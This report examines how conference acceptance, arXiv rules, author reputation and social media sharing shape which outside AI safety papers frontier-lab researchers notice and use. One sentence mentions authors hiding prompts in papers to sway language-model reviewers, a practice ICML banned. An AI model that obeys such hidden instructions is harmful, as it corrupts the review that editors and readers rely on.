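# How venues, affiliations and personal networks shape which outside AI safety research frontier labs read

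## How an outside result reaches a lab researcher

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. All three employ safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many people outside the labs study the same problems. Their results matter most when a lab uses them, because only the lab can change how it trains, tests and guards its own models. But lab staff can read only a small part of what outsiders write. Where research appears, which institution it comes from and who knows whom may all affect what they read.

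The labs divide their safety work differently. Anthropic lists an Alignment team, an Interpretability team that studies how language models work internally, a Frontier Red Team concerned with cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems, and a Societal Impacts team. At Google DeepMind, the main group working on existential risk is the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment Team. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the team's separate lines of work, including monitoring AI agents, interpretability, and ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. An outside paper therefore has to reach the right people within a lab, since a new interpretability method may matter little to someone who writes risk assessments.

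OpenAI has recently changed how it organizes safety work. Arb Research's 2025 review of technical safety work listed teams for alignment, safety systems and preparedness. In July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. By mid-August, three more people who held or had held senior safety, alignment or ethics posts had left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). An outsider whose only contact at OpenAI was one of these people may have lost their way of reaching its researchers.

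Outside safety work is AI safety research led by people a frontier lab does not employ. It comes from universities, nonprofits such as Truthful AI, independent researchers and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole field has about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 non-technical ones. The line between inside and outside work is blurred because lab researchers advise some outside projects. Shah and Farquhar count over 70 pieces of external work that their team advised in two years, and a lab employee knew about each of them long before it was public.

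### Noticed, opened, believed, used

Suppose a doctoral student finds a way to detect when a model is deceiving its user. Before the method can protect anyone, someone at a lab has to notice the paper, read it, believe the result and use it. Use, or uptake, means applying the result in the lab's training, testing, monitoring or safeguards.

Whether a lab researcher notices an outside result depends on where they look and whom they talk to. The venue (the conference, journal, preprint server, forum or blog where the work appears) matters because each has its own readers. Someone who follows the Alignment Forum, an online forum for alignment research with restricted membership, but never reads conference programmes will miss some work presented at conferences. Researchers also hear about work from colleagues. *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use* (Tenopir, King and colleagues, 2015)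 reports a 2012 survey that asked faculty at five US universities about the last article they had read. About three-quarters already knew of the information in it before reading. Of the 400 who said where they had first learned of it, a third named a journal article and a fifth named a colleague, in conversation or by email. Among the 45 in engineering, technology and mathematics, a third named a colleague. Fewer than 8% of the faculty answered, and the survey predates the current volume of machine learning preprints (papers posted publicly before or without peer review), so the exact shares will not carry over to a lab in 2026. Still, colleagues were a common source even for people with good libraries. Affiliation probably matters less at this stage, though a famous institution has a press office and followers who can spread its work.

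Venпues, affiliations and personal networks can matter most when a researcher decides whether to open a paper, with only a title, some names and perhaps an abstract to go on. In *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?*, Bao and Teplitskiy (2023) review earlier findings that readers can't easily judge quality at a glance, so they rely on the standing of the paper or its author, including how often others have cited it. A venue, name or affiliation used this way is a screening cue, and a friend's recommendation serves the same purpose. Readers also pick papers that others have cited and then cite those papers themselves, which makes the next reader more likely to pick them.

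Once a researcher opens a paper, its content can outweigh cues such as peer review, a respected group or an author the researcher knows and trusts. Those cues may still earn a result more credit, but a lab team can also run its own test. Shah and Farquhar recall that a couple of years ago, the prevailing opinion was that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, was often unfaithful to its real reasoning and so of little use to safety. They doubted this, arguing that a model may not need the written steps on easy tasks but cannot solve hard ones without them. Their team tested the argument experimentally and published the results. A team with the resources to do this does not have to take a claim on trust, but it has to care enough about the claim to test it.

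Whether a lab uses a result depends partly on how well it works in practice and how much engineering it requires, which have little to do with where the paper appeared. Shah and Farquhar's team tried sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable parts, on a variety of practical tasks. The results were mostly negative, and the team moved most of its interpretability effort to other topics. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, were added to Google's production safeguards, but adding them was complex because they touch many parts of the infrastructure. A personal tie could still help, since somebody inside the lab has to argue for the engineering time.

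If the steps happen in order, the chance that a lab uses a result is a product:

P(used) = P(noticed) × P(opened, if noticed) × P(believed, if opened) × P(used, if believed)

A cue that doubles any one factor doubles a paper's chance of being used. If a cue acts at several steps, its effects multiply. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if a familiar name doubles the chance that someone opens a paper and raises the chance that they believe it by half, the paper is three times as likely to be used, with the other factors unchanged. It is hard to learn what researchers read from uptake alone, because an unused paper may have failed at any of the four steps. From outside, a paper that nobody noticed looks the same as one that a team tested and rejected.

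Researchers do not always notice a paper, open it, believe its result and use it in that order. A researcher may hear a result explained over lunch, believe it and never open the paper. When a lab employee has advised the work from the start, that employee knows the result before publication, and the remaining question is whether the rest of the lab believes it and has a use for it.

### More papers than hours

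Lab researchers have to be selective about what they read. ICLR and ICML, two of the three leading machine learning conferences, accepted 999 papers on AI safety in 2026, based on a count in which a language model classified the papers. Spending 15 minutes on each would take about 250 hours, or more than six 40-hour weeks. That total excludes NeurIPS, the third conference, as well as preprints, forum posts and lab reports.

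Fifteen minutes is also only enough time to skim a paper. The academics whom Tenopir and colleagues surveyed spent 32 minutes on an article on average, and at that pace the same papers would take 533 hours. They read about 21 articles a month, so one of them would need about four years to read them all. That rate seems stable, since respondents to a later survey, from 2018, reported reading almost 20 a month, according to Digital Scholarship. Lab researchers may well read more, or faster, but they would have to read many times more to keep up.

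Preprints add far more papers to read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowMe Paper Radar*, collected 14,461 AI-related papers from the preprint server arXiv in the 30 days to 3 November 2026. Spending one minute on each would take 241 hours. A keyword search quickly removes the majority that have nothing to do with safety, but Chen and colleagues point out that such a search can still return hundreds or thousands of recent papers without showing which deserve a close reading. Even in its professional 2025 review of the field, Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, left out whole areas, and still called the result too long to read.

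Chen and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Ant Group, built a tool that uses author reputation to screen new papers. It scores each paper by topic, then multiplies the score by the reputation of the paper's strongest identified author. They tested it on 10,386 papers from September and October 2026. Of the 301 papers with an author from their catalogue of established researchers, 22.6% reached the top tenth for early citations, compared with 11.5% of comparable papers without one. A busy reader therefore has reason to consider author reputation. But those 301 papers supplied only 68 of the 790 in the top tenth, so someone who read only work by catalogued researchers would have missed more than nine-tenths of the highly cited papers. Citations are also an imperfect measure of merit, because prominent authors attract them partly by being prominent, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge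 that their results don't fully separate merit from attention.

When a reading list was ranked by topic and recency alone, an average of 8.2% of the top fifty papers in a research direction had a catalogued author. Adding reputation to the ranking raised that share to 58.4%.

AI could ease the constraint, since a language model can read all 999 papers in an afternoon. The database behind *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* condenses each paper so that an AI can search them all for those relevant to a particular problem. That database lets an AI filter papers by content, whereas the Ant Group tool, which is also automated, relies on names. Automation could therefore weaken the old cues or entrench them, depending on what its designers have it rank by. A person still has to decide which of the selected papers to believe.

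### Indirect evidence about reading

A brief search in December 2026 found no public study that measured what safety staff at frontier labs read. The closest was *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, in which about 28 machine learning researchers, who were not a sample of lab safety staff, rated safety readings. Because the organisers chose the readings, the ratings offer some evidence about what persuades people once they are reading a text, but not about whether they would have come across it themselves.

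The remaining evidence is indirect. The closest evidence of what lab staff read is their own accounts of their habits, such as the description by Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, of how he finds papers. Few people write such accounts, and those who do may not resemble their colleagues. People can also misremember what they read, which is why Tenopir and colleagues asked about the last article read rather than about reading in general. Staff accounts of influence are even weaker evidence. Shah and Farquhar's impression is that their team moved the field towards valuing chain of thought, but they are not neutral judges of their own team's influence.

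Citation and co-authorship data cover thousands of papers and do not depend on anyone's memory, but a citation does not prove that the citing author read the paper. Bao and Teplitskiy distinguish substantive citations, which acknowledge a real influence, from rhetorical ones, which an author adds to persuade the audience. In surveys, authors admit to citing papers they had not read carefully. One study that Bao and Teplitskiy discuss classed 9.5% of a sample of citations in psychology as outright mischaracterisations of the cited work. Rhetorical citations make it particularly hard to measure how venue and affiliation affect what lab researchers read, because citing a prominent paper is more persuasive than citing an obscure one. Prestigious work could therefore collect more citations from lab authors even if they read both kinds equally. Co-authorship shows that two people were in contact,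 but not whether the contact led to the paper or resulted from it.

Outside research can also influence a lab without being cited. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, notes that many ideas in the field exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at labs and shared offices. Arb Research worked from public material and mostly left out privately shared documents and chat groups. If much research reaches labs through informal ties, citation counts will miss that influence.

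Documented use is the strongest evidence that a result mattered. A lab may name an outside method in a paper, a blog post or a system card, which it publishes with a model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Such a record shows that the lab used the method, but usually not whether an engineer found it on arXiv or heard about it from a former office-mate. The public record is also badly incomplete. Shah and Farquhar say that most of their team's work on mitigations is unpublished, and a lab can adopt an outside idea in such work without citing anyone. The lack of a public record is therefore weak evidence that a lab ignored a result.

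Experiments from other fields can isolate a cause, which the other kinds of evidence rarely can. If an experimenter gives the same manuscript to two groups of reviewers and shows only one group the authors' names, any difference in their verdicts must come from the names or from chance. These results are hard to apply to a lab because reviewers have agreed to read whatever an editor sends them. The experiments are therefore mainly evidence about whether a reader believes a paper, and much weaker evidence about whether a lab researcher with many others to choose from would open it.

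## What acceptance at a peer-reviewed venue adds

Machine learning researchers publish most of their peer-reviewed work at conferences, while scientists in many other fields use journals. A lab researcher who sees that ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS accepted a safety paper knows that several people have read and scored it. Acceptance is a reason to read the paper, or to believe it, if reviewers can tell strong papers from weak ones and the decision comes while the paper still matters.

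### How a conference reviews a paper

Authors submit papers by a fixed deadline, usually with their names removed. The organisers assign several reviewers to each paper, often people who have submitted papers themselves, and put a more experienced researcher, the area chair, in charge of it. Even when names are removed, reviewers can often work out who wrote a paper, particularly if a preprint is already online, so well-known authors may still get gentler treatment.

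A large conference has to match thousands of papers with reviewers at the same time, and the matches can be poor. The Reinforcement Learning Conference, which is smaller and more specialised, has decided to stop matching papers all at once. In October the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the conference's papers, began taking submissions all year round. Its editors explained that assignments made all at once depend on who is available, not necessarily on who knows the subject. A paper on an unusual safety topic is probably more exposed to this problem, since fewer reviewers will know the topic.

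Each reviewer writes a report and gives the paper a score. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) reproduces part of the scale that NeurIPS used. A 3 meant a clear rejection that the reviewer promised to argue for. A 1 meant that the paper was trivial, wrong or already known, and included the comment "I'm surprised anybody wrote such a paper."

The authors then write a rebuttal, in which they can correct a misreading, add an experiment or concede a point. The reviewers discuss the paper and sometimes change their scores. The area chair weighs the reports and recommends a decision, which more senior chairs check. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS generally accept 20 to 30% of submissions.

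Reviewers are unpaid and normally judge an experiment from its description, without rerunning it. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, overworked academics increasingly have ChatGPT do their reviewing. ICML has condemned the practice, and has also banned authors from hiding prompts in their papers to get a favourable review from a language model.

A lab researcher can sometimes learn more from a reviewer's specific objection than from a paper's acceptance. Many reviews are public on OpenReview, a website that the big conferences use to run their reviewing. But reading reviews takes time, which a researcher who uses the venue to screen papers is trying to save.

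### How often two committees disagree

NeurIPS has twice tested its own reviewing by sending some papers to two committees that worked independently. In 2014, 166 papers went through the whole experiment. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* gives the results:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

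The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26%. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the programme that year, had predicted 25% and 20%, and the median guess in a wider poll was around 30%.

The two committees disagreed on 26% of papers, but most of their agreement was about rejections. Committee 2 would have accepted only 22 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, so about half of the conference programme depended on which committee a paper was assigned to.

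The committees still agreed much more than they would have by chance. If both had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have agreed on about 11 acceptances (43 × 44 ÷ 166) and disagreed about 64 papers. They actually agreed on 22 acceptances and disagreed about 43 papers. Committee 2 accepted 51% of the papers that Committee 1 accepted, and 18% of those that Committee 1 rejected. Acceptance is therefore evidence that other experts would approve of a paper, though they might easily have rejected it.

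NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was about five times bigger. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that two committees each reviewed the same 10% of submissions and disagreed about 23% of them. As in 2014, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again. The process had not become noticeably less consistent as the conference grew.

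Beygelzimer and colleagues also conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices, so acceptance would likely depend more on which reviewers a paper happened to get. Readers may therefore be more impressed by a low acceptance rate than they should be.

After the 2021 experiment, NeurIPS looked at why its committees had disagreed. Many of the papers were borderline, and in a few harder cases expert reviewers held opposing views. In other cases one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or earlier work that was too similar. These cases matter most to someone at a lab who is thinking of building on a result, because they show that a wrong proof can get past a whole committee. When the organisers asked the chairs about the split decisions, the chair stood by their own committee's decision in 45% of the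 responses and thought the other committee had been right in 7%.

These are the best data available on what acceptance means, since they come from controlled experiments at a conference where safety researchers publish, but they cover machine learning in general. Committees may agree less about safety papers, since researchers dispute which safety problems are worth working on, or they may agree more. If the 2014 pattern held for the 999 safety papers that ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026, a second set of committees would have replaced about 500 of them with papers that the first set rejected. A lab researcher who read only accepted papers would miss those replacements.

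### Which safety topics conferences accept

The count of 999 comes from a dataset of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026, except for NeurIPS 2026, which was still to come when its creators compiled it. They had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning risks from frontier models and misalignment
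- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety papers. It then assigned each to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
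| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share rose about 25-fold in seven years, with most of the rise after 2023. The exact figures depend on how the model separated safety from related topics such as hallucinations or fairness, a boundary the dataset's creators acknowledge is fuzzy. They have published the model's reasoning for each paper so that others can check it. Classification error would have to be very large, and grow over time, to explain the increase.

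This growth has made acceptance much less useful as a filter. In 2019, a lab researcher could have skimmed every accepted safety paper in an afternoon, but skimming the 2026 papers would take weeks. Researchers now need some further way to choose among accepted papers.

The accepted papers also cover safety research very unevenly. Interpretability accounts for 657 of them, alignment training for 457, adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them) for 298, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) for 286. Together these four topics make up almost three-quarters of the total. Only 34 papers are about scheming and deception. Nine are about AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Five are about model organisms, models that researchers train to have a flaw, such as a hidden goal, so they can study it. Three are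 about biological risk, and two are about AI welfare.

The true numbers for the rarest topics are probably somewhat higher. Each paper could have only one topic, so the model may have filed a paper that used a model organism to study deception under deception rather than model organisms. Even so, a lab researcher who followed only the conferences would see very little research on control or AI welfare. The data cover only accepted papers, so they can't show whether reviewers rejected work on these topics or few people submitted it. An outside researcher deciding where to send a paper on control therefore can't conclude from nine accepted papers in eight years that reviewers dislike the subject.

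### Whether the verdict comes too late

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Hobbhahn added that three months at the frontier is like three years anywhere else.

If anything, three months is an underestimate. NeurIPS 2021 took submissions in late May and announced its decisions in late September. The deadlines of the three big conferences fall roughly four months apart, so a paper finished on a random day waits about two months before review can begin. The conferences reject at least 70% of submissions, so many authors have to revise and resubmit elsewhere. By the time a paper is accepted, a lab may have replaced the model the authors tested.

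Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually already seen a big paper on Twitter by the time it appears at a conference. If so, acceptance doesn't help lab researchers notice the papers that matter most to the field, and many researchers will already have decided whether to read them.

Labs have reason to follow the research of the organisations that Hobbhahn and Gleave lead, so both are well placed to know how news of a paper spreads. But they were talking about the field as a whole, not about what lab staff read, and Gleave's remark was about big papers. A paper by an unknown doctoral student may get no attention when it first goes online. Someone at a lab could first come across it in a conference programme, even if it is six months old by then. The delay therefore weakens the case for peer review most for authors who already have an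 audience.

Acceptance can also help a paper that people have already seen as a preprint. Someone who saved the preprint and forgot about it may go back to it, and an engineer who wants to use its method may find it easier to persuade colleagues once the paper has passed review. Both effects seem plausible, but nobody has measured either at a frontier lab.

### The dispute over academic publishing

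Many safety researchers outside universities skip conferences. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, challenged them in *Publish or perish*, a short 2023 forum post recounting several conversations with them. They told Krueger that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Krueger answered that they were missing people they did not know, some of whom might have valuable expertise, and that machine learning researchers were becoming much more interested in safety. They then said that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and finally that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Krueger concluded that funders might have to require grantees to produce work that outsiders can follow.

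Krueger also offered a more cynical explanation, while denying that anyone was acting in bad faith. On this account, researchers who don't publish properly build a moat around their work, because anyone who wants to enter the area has to talk to them and nobody more skilled comes along to show that they are wrong. Several commenters rejected this. They pointed out that anyone can read forum posts for free, and said that the time publishing takes was an obvious and sufficient explanation.

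The most detailed reply came from a commenter who works full-time on alignment and draws on neuroscience. It makes three main claims:

1. Anyone who can write a machine learning paper can also write a blog post without the jargon of the safety community. The post takes far less time and has a comparable chance of reaching machine learning researchers.
2. Authors who want something that looks serious and is easy to cite can put a paper on arXiv and skip the review.
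3. For some projects, getting into a conference would cut the amount of research done and shared with other safety researchers by half or more, especially if it changed what people chose to work on.

Acceptance does not guarantee that a paper will be read closely. The commenter added that when they had studied a peer-reviewed paper and contacted its author, the author sometimes said they might be the first person to read it closely, apart from close collaborators and the referees.

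Another commenter, who writes for both journals and forums, defended Krueger. They argued that most of the benefit of a publication goes to other people, so researchers who consider only what they themselves gain and lose will publish too little. They also thought reviewers would quickly demolish some of the work on the forums because its writers had unknowingly repeated earlier research. But they agreed that an arXiv paper was a good place to start, as it brings many of the benefits without the effort of review.

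Both sides see value in a clearly written preprint, so they disagree only about whether peer review adds enough to justify the extra months. Much of what Krueger wants comes from writing for strangers and answering their objections, and an author gets that benefit whether or not the conference accepts the paper. Given how often committees disagree, that benefit may be a better reason to submit than the hope of acceptance.

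The claim that a post reaches as many readers as a paper is weaker than it looks, because the commenter reached neuroscientists by emailing them, asking for feedback and discussing their papers. Krueger's defender replied that few people are so proactive. An author who won't do that may need a conference more. The defender also argued that early-career researchers without a doctorate struggle to be taken seriously unless they have a record that others can easily check. An accepted paper may therefore do more to get its author's next paper taken seriously than to attract readers itself.

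Nobody in this exchange had data on readers, and Krueger mainly wanted to reach academics, whom the post treats as a separate community from industry lab staff. For an outsider who wants to reach a lab, the exchange is more useful for the drawbacks it describes than as evidence about who reads what.

### A journal built for alignment research

In *An Alignment Journal* (April 2026), Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues set out their plan for a new journal meant to offer serious review without the long wait. They argue that conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities and rely on rushed, weakly motivated reviewers. Online forums are fast, but only the most popular posts get close expert attention. They plan to choose reviewers for their expertise and pay them, probably $500 to $2,000 per review.

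They proposed this formula as a starting point:

Payment = quality × ($100 + $20 × pages) + $100 × weeks early + $300 for writing the reviewer abstract

Quality is 1 for a standard review and 2 for an excellent one. Appendices don't count towards the page total, and "early" means before a four-week deadline. For a 20-page paper, the first part is $100 + $400 = $500. A standard review delivered a week early earns $500 + $100 = $600. An excellent review delivered two weeks early, by the reviewer who also writes the abstract, earns $1,000 + $200 + $300 = $1,500.

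The organisers think spending about $3,000 per paper on reviewers is reasonable because they estimate that a typical research paper in the US costs between $50,000 and $200,000 to produce. They had tried a simpler scheme with lower fees for the proceedings of a 2025 alignment conference. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer follow-up questions, which suggests that a bonus for an early report may not be enough to get prompt replies in the discussion that follows.

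The reviewer abstract is the part of the plan most relevant to what busy people read. One reviewer of each accepted paper writes a few paragraphs on what it contributes, where it is weak and who would benefit from reading it. This is meant to help people decide whether to open the paper, so it serves as a replacement for cues such as venue and author. In one frank example from the trial, an anonymous reviewer called the main result of a paper by John Dunbar and the well-known computer scientist Scott Aaronson "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. A lab researcher could learn that from the reviewer abstract in a minute or two, but probably not from the paper's own abstract or the name of a conference.

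The journal also has direct links to frontier labs. *The Alignment Journal*, the post that introduced its boards, lists Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who works on OpenAI's safety team, as one of the journal's seven advisers. Two other advisers, Victoria Krakovna and Marcus Hutter, are researchers at Google DeepMind, and Benjamin Van Roy, one of the eight senior editors, leads a team there. Advisers don't normally handle papers, but they can see the whole editorial process, so some lab staff will see what outsiders are submitting and may mention it to colleagues.

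However, the journal will probably do little for the most practical outside work. Its editors want theorems, formal frameworks and precise arguments that would still matter if any particular model or benchmark disappeared. They welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier models, but they expect to reject most benchmark papers without review, along with evaluations that don't advance theory and interpretability findings without a formal claim. A lab team looking for a better test or safeguard would have to look elsewhere. The journal also normally requires authors to post a preprint before they submit, so its reviews can help readers judge a paper but will rarely be how they first learn of it.

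MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal opened to all authors on 22 October 2026. The organisers hope eventually to publish papers about a month after receiving them, though they expect to be slower at first. When the journal opened, its website showed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total, and three had signed up.

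## arXiv preprints and the social media posts that spread them

arXiv, where machine learning researchers commonly post their preprints, is a free online archive of nearly three million papers, mostly in computer science, physics and mathematics. It belonged to Cornell University until July 2026, when it became an independent nonprofit.

Before arXiv, early access to new physics papers depended heavily on personal connections. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, recalls that the major institutes of the 1980s mailed printed preprints only to their friends, because postage cost money. The physicist Paul Ginsparg automated the exchange with arXiv in 1991. Anyone can now read a new paper the day it goes online, but posting one is harder, and personal ties still help with that.

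### What arXiv checks

Volunteer moderators check that each submission is on topic, reads like a scholarly paper and contains original research before it goes online. They can decline course projects, research proposals and papers that need major revision. They do not peer review submissions or give authors feedback on the work.

Sigurðsson says moderators usually glance at the title and abstract, and often know the people involved. An established author's next paper normally passes unless something raises a concern, while new authors get a closer look. Ginsparg told Singh (2025), who studies how AI is changing scientific work, that the process is more "career review" than peer review. Moderators can judge a paper this quickly only if they know its authors, or at least the arguments that keep coming up in the field.

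Language models have made a moderator's quick look at a submission less reliable. Ginsparg told Singh that the abstract of a paper with little substance can now look reasonable, and that a moderator may have to follow the argument to find the gaps. arXiv's rejection rate has risen sharply since 2023, which Ginsparg attributes mainly to new submitters. An honest newcomer to AI safety can therefore be hard to tell at first from the submitters moderators have most reason to distrust.

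A paper's presence on arXiv is very weak evidence that its results are right. Waiting for peer review may not help a lab researcher much either. According to Sigurðsson, several studies have found that most papers change little in review, although even a tiny change, such as adding the word "no", can matter a great deal.

Moderators also decide which subject class a paper belongs in. The main classes for AI include cs.LG (machine learning), cs.CL (language), cs.AI (artificial intelligence) and cs.CY (computers and society). arXiv announces new papers in a separate mailing for each class, so the choice affects who notices a paper. Authors can list a paper in more than one class, though moderators from each may then check it.

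### The case for putting forum posts on arXiv

A preprint can reach a lab months before a conference would decide whether to accept it. Other authors are used to citing the format, and Google Scholar and similar tools index it. A 2022 post on LessWrong, the open forum linked to the Alignment Forum, used these advantages to argue that many forum posts should also go on arXiv. It argued that more people would find the work by searching, some would cite it, and the visible citations would attract more readers. An arXiv paper would also establish more firmly who had the idea first.

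One commenter had prepared evidence summaries for governments and companies, and almost always left out anything that Google Scholar or a publication repository did not index. Another doubted that arXiv would add much, because searches for AI safety topics already brought up the forums first and web pages are easier to read than PDFs. Both may be right, but about different readers. An arXiv copy of a forum post adds little for a lab safety researcher who follows the forums, but it could reach an engineer who searches for a method by topic and might never find the post.

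The post also said that most LessWrong posts should stay off arXiv, and that a preprint is most useful when the intended audience is wider than the forum. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who commented on the post, suggested that work that took less than 300 hours probably did not belong on arXiv, and warned that a first research project is usually not good enough. He also advised authors to use standard conference formatting and not to file technical deep learning papers only under cs.AI.

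The post estimated that submitting takes less than an hour if everything goes well, but the times its commenters reported varied widely. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv usually needed under 15 minutes, but that was for work already written as a paper. When David Manheim and a co-author turned a conceptual blog post into a paper, the co-author logged 89 hours, and Manheim guessed at another 20 to 60. Much of that time went on figures and citations that Manheim thought improved the work. An earlier paper of Manheim's on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once people aim for it, also began as a forum post. The paper gained seven citations in its first year and about 50 more afterwards.

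arXiv can also refuse. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, submitted a post on grokking, in which a model suddenly learns to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. arXiv rejected a crude PDF of the post and then a properly typeset version, although Hendrycks had heard that one of its moderators liked the content. It gave no explanation for the second rejection.

One commenter claimed that arXiv moderators are especially hostile to independent researchers without a doctorate or a good affiliation. Manheim replied that he had posted papers without an affiliation and had no trouble. These are a few anecdotes, and nobody in the discussion knew how often arXiv turned away unaffiliated authors.

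A later rule weakens the 2022 post's argument for putting conceptual work on arXiv. In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. The 2022 post's candidates included long reports on when advanced AI might arrive and why it might seek power. If a moderator classed such a report as a position paper today, it would have to pass peer review first and would lose the head start that a preprint normally gives.

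### The rules for newcomers

Until January 2026, a first-time author with an email address from a university or research institute could usually submit to arXiv without anyone vouching for them. Ginsparg described to Singh an exchange of under five minutes in which a chatbot, asked how to publicise a new theory of the universe, produced a professional-looking paper and advised registering with an institutional address.

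Since 21 January, an institutional address has no longer been enough. A first-time submitter generally needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. An endorser typically needs between two and five papers that went on arXiv between three months and five years ago, according to arXiv's help page *How do I become an endorser?*

Academics formally lost the most, because authors without an institution generally needed an endorsement already. But a doctoral student can ask a supervisor, as arXiv recommends, while an unaffiliated author may have to write to a stranger. arXiv suggests looking for endorsers among researchers whose papers the new work cites, and a link below each abstract shows who qualifies. It advises against emailing large numbers of endorsers or pestering anyone.

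The endorser only has to confirm that the paper suits the field and that its author knows the basics. They don't have to read it in detail or check that it is correct. Some endorsers are cautious anyway, and one academic asks strangers for a full draft and runs it through an automated AI review before deciding.

arXiv's endorsement rule makes personal connections useful even before a paper is posted for lab researchers to read. Someone who has worked under a mentor at a lab probably knows several possible endorsers. But an author needs only one, and does not need another endorsement to post again in the same field.

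arXiv's newest restriction is a cap on submissions, which Boboris (2026) announced on its behalf in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a stopgap from 1 October. Each submitter can send in at most two new papers per calendar month and have at most three active submissions at a time. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

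Few safety researchers working alone finish more than two papers a month, so the cap will rarely stop them directly. But rejected submissions also count towards the limit, as Avasthi (2026), a scientist and critic of the policy, points out. Under the present rules, Nanda's two failed attempts would have used up a month's allowance if both had fallen in the same month. Teams have more room because co-authors can take turns submitting. The limit applies only to the person who submits, as the blogger telescoper (2026) notes.

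Slower moderation probably affects more people than the cap does. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that the flood of poor papers can delay good ones by days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026, 404 Media).

Mistakes with AI tools can also now bring heavier penalties. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), arXiv said in May that it would ban authors for a year if it found incontrovertible evidence of problems such as invented references. Someone who writes alone has no co-author to catch an invented reference before submission.

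### Accounts that choose papers for others

More than 14,000 AI-related preprints appear on arXiv each month. Many researchers let others sort through them first, including a few widely followed accounts on X (formerly Twitter).

In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied the accounts of AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, the only two they found that regularly share new arXiv preprints with a large audience and do not focus on promoting their own work. Half of the papers these accounts shared had been on arXiv for less than a day, and 95% for less than a week. AK also shared 65% of the papers that Komatsuzaki shared.

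The dataset runs from December 2018 to October 2023 and contains full records for more than 8,000 shared papers. AK shared 9,171 papers in that time, about 160 a month. At that pace today, the account would share roughly 1% of new AI-related preprints.

To see whether shared papers attracted more citations, Weissburg and colleagues paired each one with a similar paper that the accounts had not shared. They matched the pairs on nine characteristics:

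- publication year, venue and open access
- number of authors
- the first author's citations and h-index (the largest number *h* for which an author has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each)
- the highest citation count and the highest h-index among all the authors
- topic, measured by how closely a language model's numerical representations of the titles and abstracts agreed

They could not find a match for every paper. The medians for the matched papers were:

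| Account | Matched papers | Median citations, shared | Median citations, not shared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AK | 6,890 | 24 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Komatsuzaki | 955 | 31 | 12 | 2.6 |

Weissburg and colleagues summarise the difference as two to three times as many citations, which slightly overstates it for AK. They matched on the authors' citation records, so the authors' fame cannot explain much of the gap.

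A shared paper could still have been better than its pair. Weissburg and colleagues checked this with conference review scores, which they could find for both papers in 939 of 7,222 pairs. They found no significant difference in the scores. They then used the scores to adjust their estimate of the effect:

Effect = (share of shared papers that are highly cited − share of unshared papers that are highly cited) − (share of shared papers with high review scores − share of unshared papers with high review scores)

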